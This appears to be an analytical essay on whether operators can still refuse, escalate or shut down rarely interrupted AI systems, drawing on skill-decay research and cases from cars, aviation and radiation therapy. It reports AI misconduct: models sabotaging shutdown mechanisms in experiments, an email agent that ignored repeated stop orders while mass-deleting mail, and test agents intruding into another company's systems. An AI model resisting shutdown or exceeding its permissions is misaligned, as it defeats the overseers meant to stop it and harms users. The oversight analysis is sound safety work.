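# Whether people can still refuse, escalate or shut down AI-assisted systems they rarely interrupt

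## What refusal, escalation and shutdown are, and when they count as working

Organisations that use artificial intelligence usually keep some way for people to interrupt it. A doctor can decline what a scan-reading program proposes, a clerk can pass an odd case to a supervisor, and someone can, at least in principle, turn the program off. Any such arrangement is an *interruption path*. Engineers build some of these paths into software, managers write others into procedures, and legislators have begun to demand them. When a system works well, months or years can pass between interruptions. Over that time the *operators*, the people on duty who use or supervise the system, forget things, change jobs and get new versions of the software. They may then be unable to interrupt the system when they need to, even if the path still exists.

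*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, describes a hospital AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If a radiologist thinks the tool has got a scan wrong and changes the report it generated, that is *refusal*, in which a person declines to accept, approve or carry out what the AI proposes while the system keeps running. If the radiologist keeps seeing the same error and reports the pattern to the colleagues who monitor the tool's overall performance, that is *escalation*, in which a person or the system passes a case or an alarm to someone with more authority or skill. If the clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected conditions, that is *shutdown*, which means halting the AI system or cutting off its ability to act. A shutdown also needs a *fallback*, a way to do the work once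 the AI is off, which here would presumably be radiologists reading the scans unaided.

Refusal, escalation and shutdown take very different amounts of effort, so people get different amounts of practice at each. Changing a report takes one radiologist a few minutes and may happen every day. Suspending the tool means rearranging a department's work, and a clinical lead might never do it in a whole career.

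### On paper and in practice

A path for refusal, escalation or shutdown has *formal presence* when it exists in the design, the procedures or the law. It has *operational effectiveness* when the people on duty can use it in time and using it has the intended effect. An inspector can check formal presence from a desk, but operational effectiveness can be lost without anyone noticing, as a recent accident that did not involve AI shows.

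In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts an accident at Davis station, near Boston, early on 27 February 2026. A man fell at the foot of an escalator, the steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Some were willing to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents are thin evidence, and news of the death may have taught riders as much as the campaign did. But the button was there both times, and so far as the record shows, the difference was in what the people next to it knew and were ready to do. Perez, a law professor, concludes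 that a switch is a technical artifact, whereas stopping is a legal and institutional practice.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power (the ability to influence the system), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens. Without these, their approval is mostly a formality. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that a human can override a high-risk system's output, not just that a human is present. Gaube and colleagues warn that when people keep the oversight role but the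 conditions for it fail, they are responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, and everyone else has an illusion of control.

None of these lists includes a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues concede that "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, and that the same oversight could be effective in one setting and not in another. The clearest example is how quickly a system must be stopped. Two minutes is quick for an escalator, but it would be useless in one of Perez's hypothetical cases, where an AI agent (a system that acts by itself and has access to accounts and tools) sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

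### The six steps of an interruption

Put in the order in which an operator meets them, the requirements come to six steps:

1. Notice the problem.
2. Judge that interruption is right.
3. Find the path.
4. Have the authority and the will to use it.
5. Act in time.
6. Confirm the effect.

This is close to the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, in which monitoring succeeds when information is available and people detect it and interpret it correctly, and intervention succeeds when people are able to act and the action is feasible. They count knowing which interventions are available as part of monitoring. Finding the path is a separate step here because it is an obvious place for an unused path to fail.

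An interruption can break down at any step. One case of trouble at the first step came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and, by Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An example from aviation, without AI, shows trouble around the second and fourth steps. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The sixth step matters most with AI agents. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, so an operator who sees the agent stop may wrongly conclude that the activity has stopped too.

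Because every step has to succeed, small weaknesses multiply. Suppose an operator gets through each step 95% of the time. The chance of getting through all six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

or 74%. Now let two of the steps fall to 60%, say because the operator has never seen the shutdown screen and hesitates over the instructions:

0.95⁴ × 0.60² ≈ 0.29.

The operator still does four of the six things almost perfectly but fails to interrupt the system about seven times in ten. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured all six things for a working AI system.

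The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. This is unlikely in practice, since a newcomer who cannot find the path is probably also slower to notice the problem. Without independence, the first figure could lie anywhere from 70% to 95%, and the second anywhere from zero to 60%. If the same people tend to succeed at every step, the true figure is higher than the product, but the successes are concentrated among a few experienced operators, and the chance may be very low on a shift without them. Measuring each step only among the attempts that got through the previous steps removes the need to assume independence. The product is then exact, but somebody has to run enough attempts to measure it.

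### How the steps weaken

*Semantic navigability* is how easily a person can find the path and correctly understand its labels, states and instructions. When it is poor, people have trouble at the third step, and again at the sixth if they misread a screen that reports what has stopped. Organisations sometimes keep it poor on purpose. In another example without AI, Perez notes that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

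*Continuity familiarity* is working knowledge of the path, retained over time and through changes of staff. It affects judgement and speed as well as the ability to find the control, because someone who has used the control before has some idea of when using it is warranted and what it will disrupt. *Operator turnover*, the share of operators who leave and are replaced in a given period, reduces that knowledge even if no individual forgets anything.

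Turnover is an ordinary personnel statistic. The other two terms are not established and have no settled literature, so the evidence has to come from research on neighbouring subjects such as labelling, forgetting and training. Strength in one can also make up for weakness in the other. Clear labels may be enough to guide a newcomer, and an experienced operator can work a badly labelled panel from memory. The dangerous case is a confusing path that the staff have never used.

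### Machines that resist and stops that do not work

Much of the writing about stopping AI concerns systems that act against their own shutdown. Perez summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Whatever the true frequency, the fault in these cases lies in the AI's behaviour. Perez recommends relying on controls outside the model, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. These controls work whatever the model produces, but only if somebody on duty knows which credential to revoke.

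A stop can also be technically broken or insufficient. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, because some of their actions are irreversible. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, incidents involving physical harm or agentic systems usually lacked the technical capacity to stop, while those involving informational, economic or societal harm usually lacked anyone with the legal authority. This breakdown does not count incidents in which both were in place but the people on duty did not know how to use them.

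We can distinguish that last kind of failure from the other two by asking whether a well-practised operator, at the same desk with the same system and permissions, would have stopped it in time. If so, the AI did not defeat the stop and the wiring was sound, but the actual operator lacked the knowledge or the readiness to act on it.

### Pausing, stopping and losing control

People may also avoid using a stop because it is too drastic. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention. An emergency stop ends the process, and restarting it may be awkward and slow. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case while the AI stays active in the background. The AI then resumes, either by itself or at a person's command, and everyone can see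 that it has resumed. A system has *intervenability* if its interface properly supports such interventions.

Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries, a form of driver-assistance automation that need not involve AI in the modern sense. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off, and some then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set period would remove the need to remember. Herrmann also observes that people tend to avoid a full stop because it is disruptive, and instead let a doubtful process run or invent workarounds. On the six-step scheme that is a failure of will, and a less disruptive option would help.

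Most of Herrmann's interventions are refusals in the sense used above, since the system keeps running. Frequent small refusals probably don't keep people ready for the rare large stop. Rejecting one order in an AI-run warehouse teaches an employee something about the ordering system but little about how to run the warehouse without it. Herrmann also recommends that organisations reconfigure the system when people keep making the same intervention, so that they no longer have to. That is sensible engineering, but it removes their chances to practise. He does insist that employers must not only permit workers to intervene but also make them competent to do so and encourage them to do it. The proposal is still largely a design idea and is hard to test, because by his own account no complete intervention interface exists yet.

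*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control depends, among other things, on a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. It describes three ways intervention can fail. The action can break down (a lorry's brakes fail), come at the wrong time (a doctor rightly prescribes antibiotics but they arrive late) or happen in the wrong place (a sound fishing net hangs where there are few fish). These examples don't involve AI, but the categories also apply to it. For instance, an operator who closes a chat window while the agent's queued jobs keep running has acted in the wrong place.

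The six steps fit inside this loop. Noticing is sensing, judging is decision-making, and the next three steps make up the intervention. Confirming the effect is the sensing stage of the next round. Chin and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will do in operation, and only the latter counts towards being in control. A shutdown procedure that no one on the night shift has ever carried out adds to the system's capability but may add nothing to control. They also allow for failures that are predictable from the set-up. Their example is a person who freezes and does nothing while overseeing an assembly process too complex for them. Nothing has malfunctioned here, and a better shutdown button would not fix the problem.

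LUMINA-30's *Formal Oversight and Effective Refusal*, a recent proposal, gives reviewers a single test of whether human oversight is effective and not merely present: "Was effective human refusal still possible before irreversible consequences occurred?" It argues that approvals, logs and named supervisors are not enough to pass this test, because a process can have all of them and still move too fast for anyone to refuse in time. The test is useful because it sets a deadline for refusal, the moment after which the harm cannot be undone. The proposal is, by its own description, non-binding, and nothing suggests that a regulator or standards body has adopted it. Its examples of how refusal stops working include speed, automation and direct connection to execution, but not forgetting or staff changes.

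### The argument in outline

The case for worrying about rarely used paths, even where nobody has sabotaged them and nothing has broken, runs as follows:

1. In reliable systems, people seldom use the interruption paths.
2. Using a path takes knowledge.
3. People and organisations lose that knowledge through forgetting, staff changes and system changes.
4. Checks record that a path exists and not whether anyone can use it.
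5. So a path can pass every check and fail when somebody needs it.

The conclusion says only that this can happen. How often it does is an empirical matter, and direct evidence on AI systems is thin.

The first premise holds better for shutdown than for refusal, because even a good AI tool makes enough mistakes to keep its users refusing now and then. If a system rarely needs interrupting, it may not matter much that its operators are bad at interrupting it, since fewer failures may go unstopped overall. If a system needs interrupting once a year and its operators succeed 74% of the time, about one failure goes unstopped every four years. If its replacement needs interrupting once every five years and operators succeed 29% of the time, about one failure goes unstopped every seven years. Operators' ability to interrupt matters more when the rare failures are much worse than the common ones,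 or when organisations give the AI more to do because they assume they can stop it.

The second premise corresponds to the requirement of epistemic access, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) defines as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. How much knowledge a person needs depends on the path. Using an escalator button requires very little, and people still failed to use it. Stopping an AI agent whose work runs through several companies' services requires much more.

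Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of the third premise in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They argue that when an AI system supplies the intermediate reasoning, people stop building their own understanding of the task, and that high reliability makes this worse by removing occasions for learning and correction. They distinguish the resulting loss from automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), complacency (relaxed vigilance) and deskilling (losing the ability to do the work by hand). An alert and sceptical operator may still be unable to work out what went wrong and regain control. This is a position paper, so it argues for this effect but does not measure it. It also claims that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily, but what looks like a collapse to the people involved may not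 require a threshold. If the chance of success at each of the six steps slips from 95% to 80%, the chance of a successful interruption drops from 74% to 26%.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. A rubric in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) illustrates the premise. It gives a country's rules the top score for override and shutdown mechanisms that are comprehensive, easily accessible, clearly defined, well documented and readily available. Accessibility at least concerns the people who must use the mechanisms, but the criterion doesn't require that anyone has tried them. However, the rubric is for grading national policies, and an inspector at a particular plant or hospital may well ask for more. Where inspectors make the night shift carry out a shutdown while they watch, the premise is false, and a pass shows that the shutdown path works, at least for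 the people on duty that night.

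## Whether operators can find the stop and understand what it does

Operators who have never shut a system down have to rely on its controls, labels, on-screen messages and any written instructions within reach. Semantic navigability concerns whether those are enough, and it can fail in four ways. Operators may be unable to find the control or find out how it works, the label may mislead them, the control's effect may have changed since they learned it, or the system may show a message that gives them no reason to choose one action over another. The best-documented cases involve a car, an airliner and a radiation machine, none of which used AI. The AI case, from February 2026, did far less damage but is in some ways the clearest.

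### A button drivers had to hold down

On 28 August 2009 a California Highway Patrol officer left his family's Lexus with a dealer near San Diego for servicing and borrowed a Lexus ES 350. He took the car at 9.35 that morning, according to a sheriff's report sent to NHTSA (2009), the US road-safety regulator. Early that evening someone in the car rang the emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck and the car was going faster than 100 miles an hour. Moments later the car hit another vehicle, left the road and burned, and all four people in it died. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, said a floor mat from a different Lexus model might have interfered with the pedal.

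The car had a button instead of an ignition key. A short press stopped the engine when the car was stationary, but when it was moving the driver had to hold the button for three seconds. At 120 miles an hour, a car travels 528 feet in that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*. A driver who doesn't know the rule may press the button repeatedly without ever holding it long enough. The rule appeared deep in the owner's manual. It was not on the dashboard, according to Just Auto's report on NHTSA's findings.

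It is unclear whether the officer knew the rule or whether his own Lexus had the same feature, so the crash cannot show that the button caused the four deaths. The evidence from other drivers is better. Two years earlier, NHTSA had heard from people who pressed the button in a runaway car and failed to stop the engine, apparently because they didn't know that it worked differently while the car was moving. The regulator then tested a car and surveyed owners for its report *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration*. Of the 600 owners who replied, 59 said their car had accelerated unintentionally. That proportion is probably inflated, since owners who had had a frightening experience had more reason to reply. The survey also found that few owners knew about the delay. The manual for the 2007 car described the button in general terms and did not mention the three-second delay.

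Drivers could stop the car in two other ways. They could shift into neutral, but many complained that they couldn't find it. The "N" on the shift diagram sat closest to the gate for changing up in "Sport" mode. They could also brake, but this took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal instead of the usual 30, and the car needed over 1,000 feet to stop instead of under 200. All of these methods worked in NHTSA's tests, but the inspectors called them "not necessarily intuitive".

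The delay was presumably meant to stop an accidental press from cutting the engine on a motorway. Designers of AI controls face the same choice when they put a confirmation screen or a second password in front of a shutdown. Protecting against accidental stops makes a deliberate stop harder to work out for people who have never needed one before. The loan car made this worse, because a driver may know one car well and get into another that looks much the same.

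### Two switches on the Boeing 737

An airliner's stabilizer is a horizontal surface on the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. On the Boeing 737, an electric motor changes that angle, which is called trimming. Pilots control the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, and automatic systems can also control it. Pilots can disconnect the motor with two cutout switches between their seats if it does something they don't want. For the 737 MAX, the successor to the 737 NG, Boeing kept the two switches in place but changed their labels and functions. Boeing declined to describe the change in function in detail, so Baker and Gates (2019) worked it out from flight manuals in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*. The label wording below follows AviationHunt, a site that compares the two aircraft.

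| | 737 NG | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Left switch: label | MAIN ELECT | PRI (primary) |
| Left switch: effect | Disables the pilots' thumb switches | Disables all electric trim |
| Right switch: label | AUTOPILOT | B/U (backup) |
| Right switch: effect | Disables automatic trim | Disables all electric trim |

Neither pair of labels is clear. "Primary" and "backup" don't tell a pilot what the switches disconnect, and "autopilot" describes it too narrowly. The MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer and operated only when the autopilot was off. If Boeing had kept the old layout, a pilot trying to stop MCAS would have had to use a switch marked "autopilot" while the autopilot was already disengaged. Some pilots would have made the connection, but others might reasonably have dismissed the switch as irrelevant.

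A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which is ordinary automation and not AI, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence. MCAS first pushed the nose down at 05:40:00, and again at 05:40:22. The first officer, who had 361 total flying hours, twice suggested using the cutout switches. The captain agreed, and the crew used them at about 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS issued another nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move.

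The crew found the control within forty seconds, and it stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. But it also disabled the thumb switches they used to move the stabilizer themselves, while it was still well nose-down of neutral. The only other way to move it was a hand wheel connected to the tail by cables. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working, probably because the air was pushing too hard on the tail. For two and a half minutes the crew pulled on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. At about 05:43:11 they switched the electric trim back on and made two short nose-up inputs. MCAS activated ten seconds after that. The recordings ended at 05:43:44, and all 157 people on board died.

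Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that he had no doubt the old switches would have saved the aircraft. With those switches, Boeing could have told pilots after the earlier Lion Air MAX crash in October 2018 to use the right-hand switch alone, which would have disabled MCAS and left the thumb switches working. Boeing answered that its procedure had always been to use both switches, and that the new wiring matched the procedure. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former commercial pilot, sided with Boeing on simplicity, arguing that people pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force to save their lives are bad at troubleshooting and need something instinctive.

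Moss is right about the first minute, because the crew followed the procedure they had, and it would have disabled their thumb switches on a 737 NG too. I think they lost an option later, at 05:43, when they had discovered that the hand wheel wouldn't move and had some time to think. On the NG, they could have restored only the left switch, which would have given them back their thumb switches while MCAS stayed off. On the MAX, they couldn't restore the thumb switches without also restoring MCAS. Even on the NG, the crew would have had to know that the option existed, and neither a veteran 737 test pilot nor the pilots' union spokesman whom Baker and Gates consulted could think of any procedure that used one switch alone.

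The case also shows that an operator has to understand what a control takes away as well as what it stops. The end of Boeing's checklist suggested using the electric trim to relieve the load before cutting the trim off. The order mattered a great deal, and a two- or three-letter switch label can't convey it.

Pilots sometimes have trouble even seeing the switches. In *B737 MAX 8 Stab Trim Cutout Switch Lighting Concerns* (2024), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a captain described a night flight on which the crew looked at the cutout switches and were surprised by how they were lit. An idle conversation about MCAS had prompted the two qualified pilots to look, five years after the crash. This is a single voluntary report, and nothing went wrong on the flight.

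### A message that meant nothing

In an opinion piece for Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson describes how the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often stopped with a poorly explained error message, after which the operator could press P to proceed. The errors rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine, by his account dozens or hundreds of times a day. When serious software flaws caused a real malfunction, operators pressed P as usual, and one of them restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. Dickerson is arguing against relying too heavily on a human to confirm a machine's actions, and his daily figures are loose, but his explanation of why operators kept pressing P doesn't depend on them.

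The machine had already stopped, so the operator did not have to find a stop, only leave the machine as it was. Dickerson emphasises habit, but pressing P was also a fair response to the information on the screen. To use made-up numbers, suppose that one halt in 10,000 signals a dangerous fault and that all the messages are equally obscure. An operator who spends ten minutes looking into each halt will spend nearly 1,700 hours for every dangerous fault found, which no hospital would allow. Now suppose the machine shows a distinct warning for the dangerous fault, and that one such warning in twenty is genuine. Spending ten minutes on each of these warnings would take 200 minutes per dangerous fault found. Telling operators to take every message seriously achieves little until the messages differ in a way they can understand.

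AI systems can cause the same problem even when their messages are in clear English. An operator learns no more from "Something went wrong, would you like to continue?" than from an obscure code. To decide whether to proceed, the operator needs to know what the system was doing, what it has already done and what will happen if the work resumes.

### Typing "stop" to an AI agent

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to sort her email when it began deleting messages in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Willison (2026) reproduced her post and a screenshot of the exchange, in which the agent ran a series of commands, including what it called a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February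 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked from her phone what was going on, then repeatedly ordered the agent to stop, in messages that Krebs on Security (2026) described as frantic pleading. The deletions continued, so she ran to the computer and ended every process on it. That stopped the agent, according to a message she later sent it, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

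Yue trusted the agent because it had done well on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She thinks the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more and can lose instructions in the process. That would explain why the agent stopped asking for confirmation, but not why it ignored new instructions.

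Yue immediately saw the problem and judged correctly that the agent should stop, which are the first two of the six steps of an interruption. She had the authority, because it was her inbox, and she certainly had the will. She had trouble finding the path and acting in time. Perhaps OpenClaw had no stop that would work from a phone, or perhaps it had one and Yue, a specialist in AI safety, couldn't find it while her email disappeared. Only the second would be a failure of navigability in the strict sense, but the chat window was misleading either way. People can type "stop" there like any other message, and they naturally take that as a sign that it will work. But the agent may process a chat message late or not act on it at all, whereas ending the process removes the agent's ability to run.

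This is one user's account of a private mishap, so we can't infer from it how often agents ignore such orders. The account is still instructive because the control that worked was in another room.

### Pause, cancel, stop and revoke

Products for running AI agents may offer several controls whose names seem to mean almost the same thing. The table shows what four common words ordinarily mean when applied to an agent like Yue's. A product may use them differently, so its documentation is the only safe guide.

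| Control | What it ordinarily means | What may continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspend the current run and keep its place | Requests already sent to the mail service; a timer or another user may resume the run |
| Cancel | Withdraw one task | The agent's other tasks |
| Stop | End the current run | Scheduled runs, other agents it has started, and its access to the mail account |
| Revoke | Remove its permission to use an account | The agent itself, with its access to every other account |

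None of the four undoes anything. Mail that the agent has deleted stays deleted until somebody restores it.

In these terms, Yue stopped the agent when she ran to her computer, but she did not revoke its access. The agent was evidently running again later, because it answered her complaint with an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again. That promise did not change the agent's permissions. She might have ended the deletions from her phone by revoking the agent's access to her email, provided she knew where to find that setting and the mail service cut off existing connections immediately. People who think of the agent as a program on their computer are unlikely to look in their email account for a way to turn it off.

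It would help if each control stated what it leaves running. For example, "Stop" could become "Stop this run. Two scheduled runs remain." This is more useful than finding a better verb, and it makes the effect easier to confirm afterwards. But it gives a frightened person more to read, and Moss's objection about troubleshooting under strain applies here too. In an emergency, four precisely labelled buttons may be worse than a single general stop button, though how much that button should shut down is a separate question.

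### How instructions fall out of step

The 737 switches became confusing through a series of changes, each of them defensible. In Satcom Guru's *Connecting Dots From Command to Action* (2019), Lemme explains that the pilots' electric trim and the autopilot once had separate motors, so two switches made sense. Boeing moved to a single motor when it developed the NG but kept both switches, although the procedure was to use both. For the MAX, Boeing changed the wiring to fit the procedure and relabeled the switches. The official list of differences between the two aircraft recorded only the new labels. The edition in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 FSB Report* (2022) still lists the change as "panel nomenclature", with no change of procedure. A pilot could learn from that entry that the labels were different, but not that the MAX had removed an option.

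A warning message in the same aircraft did not work as specified. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow disagreed. But the software Boeing received showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the alert never appeared on flight 302, although the conditions for it were met.

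Training has since improved in one respect. The FAA now requires instructors to emphasise that pilots should try to reduce the load with the electric trim before using the cutout switches, and pilots must practise this at least every 36 months.

Aircraft manufacturers change their products slowly and document the changes heavily, but an organisation that buys AI services has less control over when those services change. Its written procedure might tell a clerk to ring the "model risk lead", who will open the "Automations" menu and disable the agent. If the supplier renames the menu "Workflows" in March, and in June a reorganisation divides the lead's duties between two people with new titles, the procedure will send the clerk to a role and a menu that no longer exist. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and the next review might be a year away.

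We can put rough numbers on this. If changes that break an instruction arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and somebody corrects the instruction every T years, then the share of the time for which it is accurate is, on average,

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With one such change a year and a review every two years, the instruction is right about 43% of the time, and has only a 14% chance of being right the day before a review. Reviews every six months raise the average to 79%. The formula assumes that changes are independent of one another and that each review catches everything, which is generous. It would be better to tie the correction to the change, so that nobody can rename the menu or the role without also updating the shutdown instructions. That may be impossible for changes the supplier makes, since the supplier doesn't know what its customers have written down.

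### Asking an AI assistant for directions

An AI assistant could make the stop easier to find and understand. Current models read documentation well and answer at any hour. An operator could ask "How do I stop the claims agent?" and learn which menu to use now, who currently holds the relevant role, and what will keep running. The assistant could also explain a cryptic error or tell the operator which of two similar buttons to press. It could have told the driver of a loaned Lexus to hold the button for three seconds. For people who are new or working alone at night, this would surely be better than a binder last revised two years ago.

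Operators need directions most when something has already gone wrong, and the same fault may affect the assistant. In the worst arrangement, the operator asks the misbehaving agent itself, as Yue did when she asked hers to describe what it was doing. A separate assistant is safer, but it may run on the same model, log in through the same account system or read the same outdated procedure. A network failure could also take both down together. A model might even give wrong directions because of whatever makes it resist shutdown in experiments, which is less likely but more serious.

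Whether an assistant helps operators find the stop depends on how often it is right during failures, which may be very different from how often it is right in general. Suppose operators find the stop 60% of the time unaided, 95% of the time with sound directions and 30% of the time with wrong ones, because they lose time in the wrong menu. If the assistant is right 99% of the time on ordinary days, a trial on an ordinary day will show operators succeeding about 94% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of real failures, they will succeed about 56% of the time, slightly worse than with no assistant. With these invented figures, the assistant helps only if it is right in more than about 46% of failures. To find out whether its assistant helps, an organisation has to test it while the main system is failing, and should include cases where the assistant and the main system share a model or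 a login.

The reply still leaves room for AI guidance, provided it is not the only guidance. A card by the desk with the control's name, what it leaves running and a telephone number will still be readable when the network is down. The assistant is most useful beforehand, when a person has time to notice its mistakes. Each week it can compare the card with the current software and staff list and tell somebody if they no longer match.

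## How knowledge of an unused procedure fades

Three things can fade when a procedure for interrupting an AI system goes unused. The first is *task skill*, the ability to do the work that the AI now does, such as reading a head scan unaided. Operators need it to spot the AI's mistakes and to run the fallback once the AI is off. The second is *memory of the procedure*, which covers which menu to open, whom to ring and in what order. The third is *readiness to act*, which is how quickly and willingly a person interrupts once there is reason to. An operator can look up the name of the control on a card by the desk, but still has to recognise that the system has gone wrong and be willing to stop it.

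People can lose their skill at a task and still remember how to stop the tool, or forget how to stop it and keep the skill. A senior radiologist may read scans expertly but not know how to suspend the tool, while a technician who finished induction last week may know the menu by heart but be unable to tell a good reading from a bad one. The best-known studies of fading measured task skill, so applying them to a forgotten stop procedure requires a further inference.

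### Forgetting after training

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled experiments in which people learned a task, left it alone for a time and then took a test again. AI played no part in them. The reviewers left out any study in which people practised during the gap, even in their heads. They expressed each loss as an effect size,

d = (M_after − M_before) / S,

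where M_before is the average score straight after training, M_after is the average score after the gap, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A d of −1 means that the average fell by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then outperform only 16% of people fresh from training.

The table below lists the effect sizes as Tatel (2023) reproduces them in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. The last column converts each one using the bell-curve assumption.

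| Time without use | Effect size (d) | Data points | Share of freshly trained people whom the average person still outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 | 51% |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 | 16% |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | 6% |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | 18% |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | 26% |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | 8% |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | 15% |
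| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | 10% |

The loss after a week is about as large as the loss after most of a year. People probably keep forgetting after the first week, so the studies with short gaps probably used different tasks from those with long gaps. In that case, the table mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task. Half of the data points come from gaps of one to seven days, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, the range that matters most for a shutdown. The paper's abstract gives the loss beyond a year as −1.4, but the table gives −1.27.

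Skill at tasks that depend on perception, problem solving and decisions faded more than skill at physical tasks (−1.15 against −0.75). Accuracy faded about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). An operator who only partly remembers a shutdown procedure may therefore carry it out quickly but incorrectly.

Two meta-analyses disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as a shutdown checklist, faster than continuous activities such as steering or problem solving. Arthur and colleagues expected fixed sequences to fade faster, because earlier experiments had fairly consistently suggested this, but they found the opposite (−0.71 for fixed sequences and −1.04 for continuous tasks). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found greater loss for fixed sequences, in line with the earlier experiments. The evidence therefore doesn't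 settle whether operators are more likely to forget the steps of a shutdown or to lose the judgement that should precede it.

People also did much worse when the later test differed from the training in place or method (−2.07, against −0.94 when the two matched). That result rests on only four data points, but it is worrying for emergency procedures, which people learn in calm conditions and need during a failure.

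Tatel revisited the question with a much larger set of 457 sources, but included only skills with a physical component. He excluded tests that people could pass by reciting the steps. When he applied the 1998 method to work published up to that year, accuracy had dropped by only 0.13 standard deviations after a week or less, but by two and a half after more than a year, based on seven data points. The early losses in the table may therefore come largely from tasks that involve more remembering and less manual work.

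*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), evidently the journal version of the same work, reports that people who didn't practice lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Tatel estimated that the whole gain disappeared within one to two and a half years. If stopping an AI system is like the skills in these studies, an operator who learned to do it at induction and first needs to do so two years later may be little better at it than someone who was never trained. It is only partly like them, because clicking through a menu takes almost no physical skill. Going by the 1998 figures, that would make the ability fade faster.

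First aid is a closer comparison, because people learn it for emergencies and may go years without using it. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. However, a 2011 paper by Boet and colleagues reports in its title that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Neither study involved AI, but both measured whether people could still carry out a procedure, which is closer to measuring their memory of it than most of this research gets.

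### Airline pilots with the automation off

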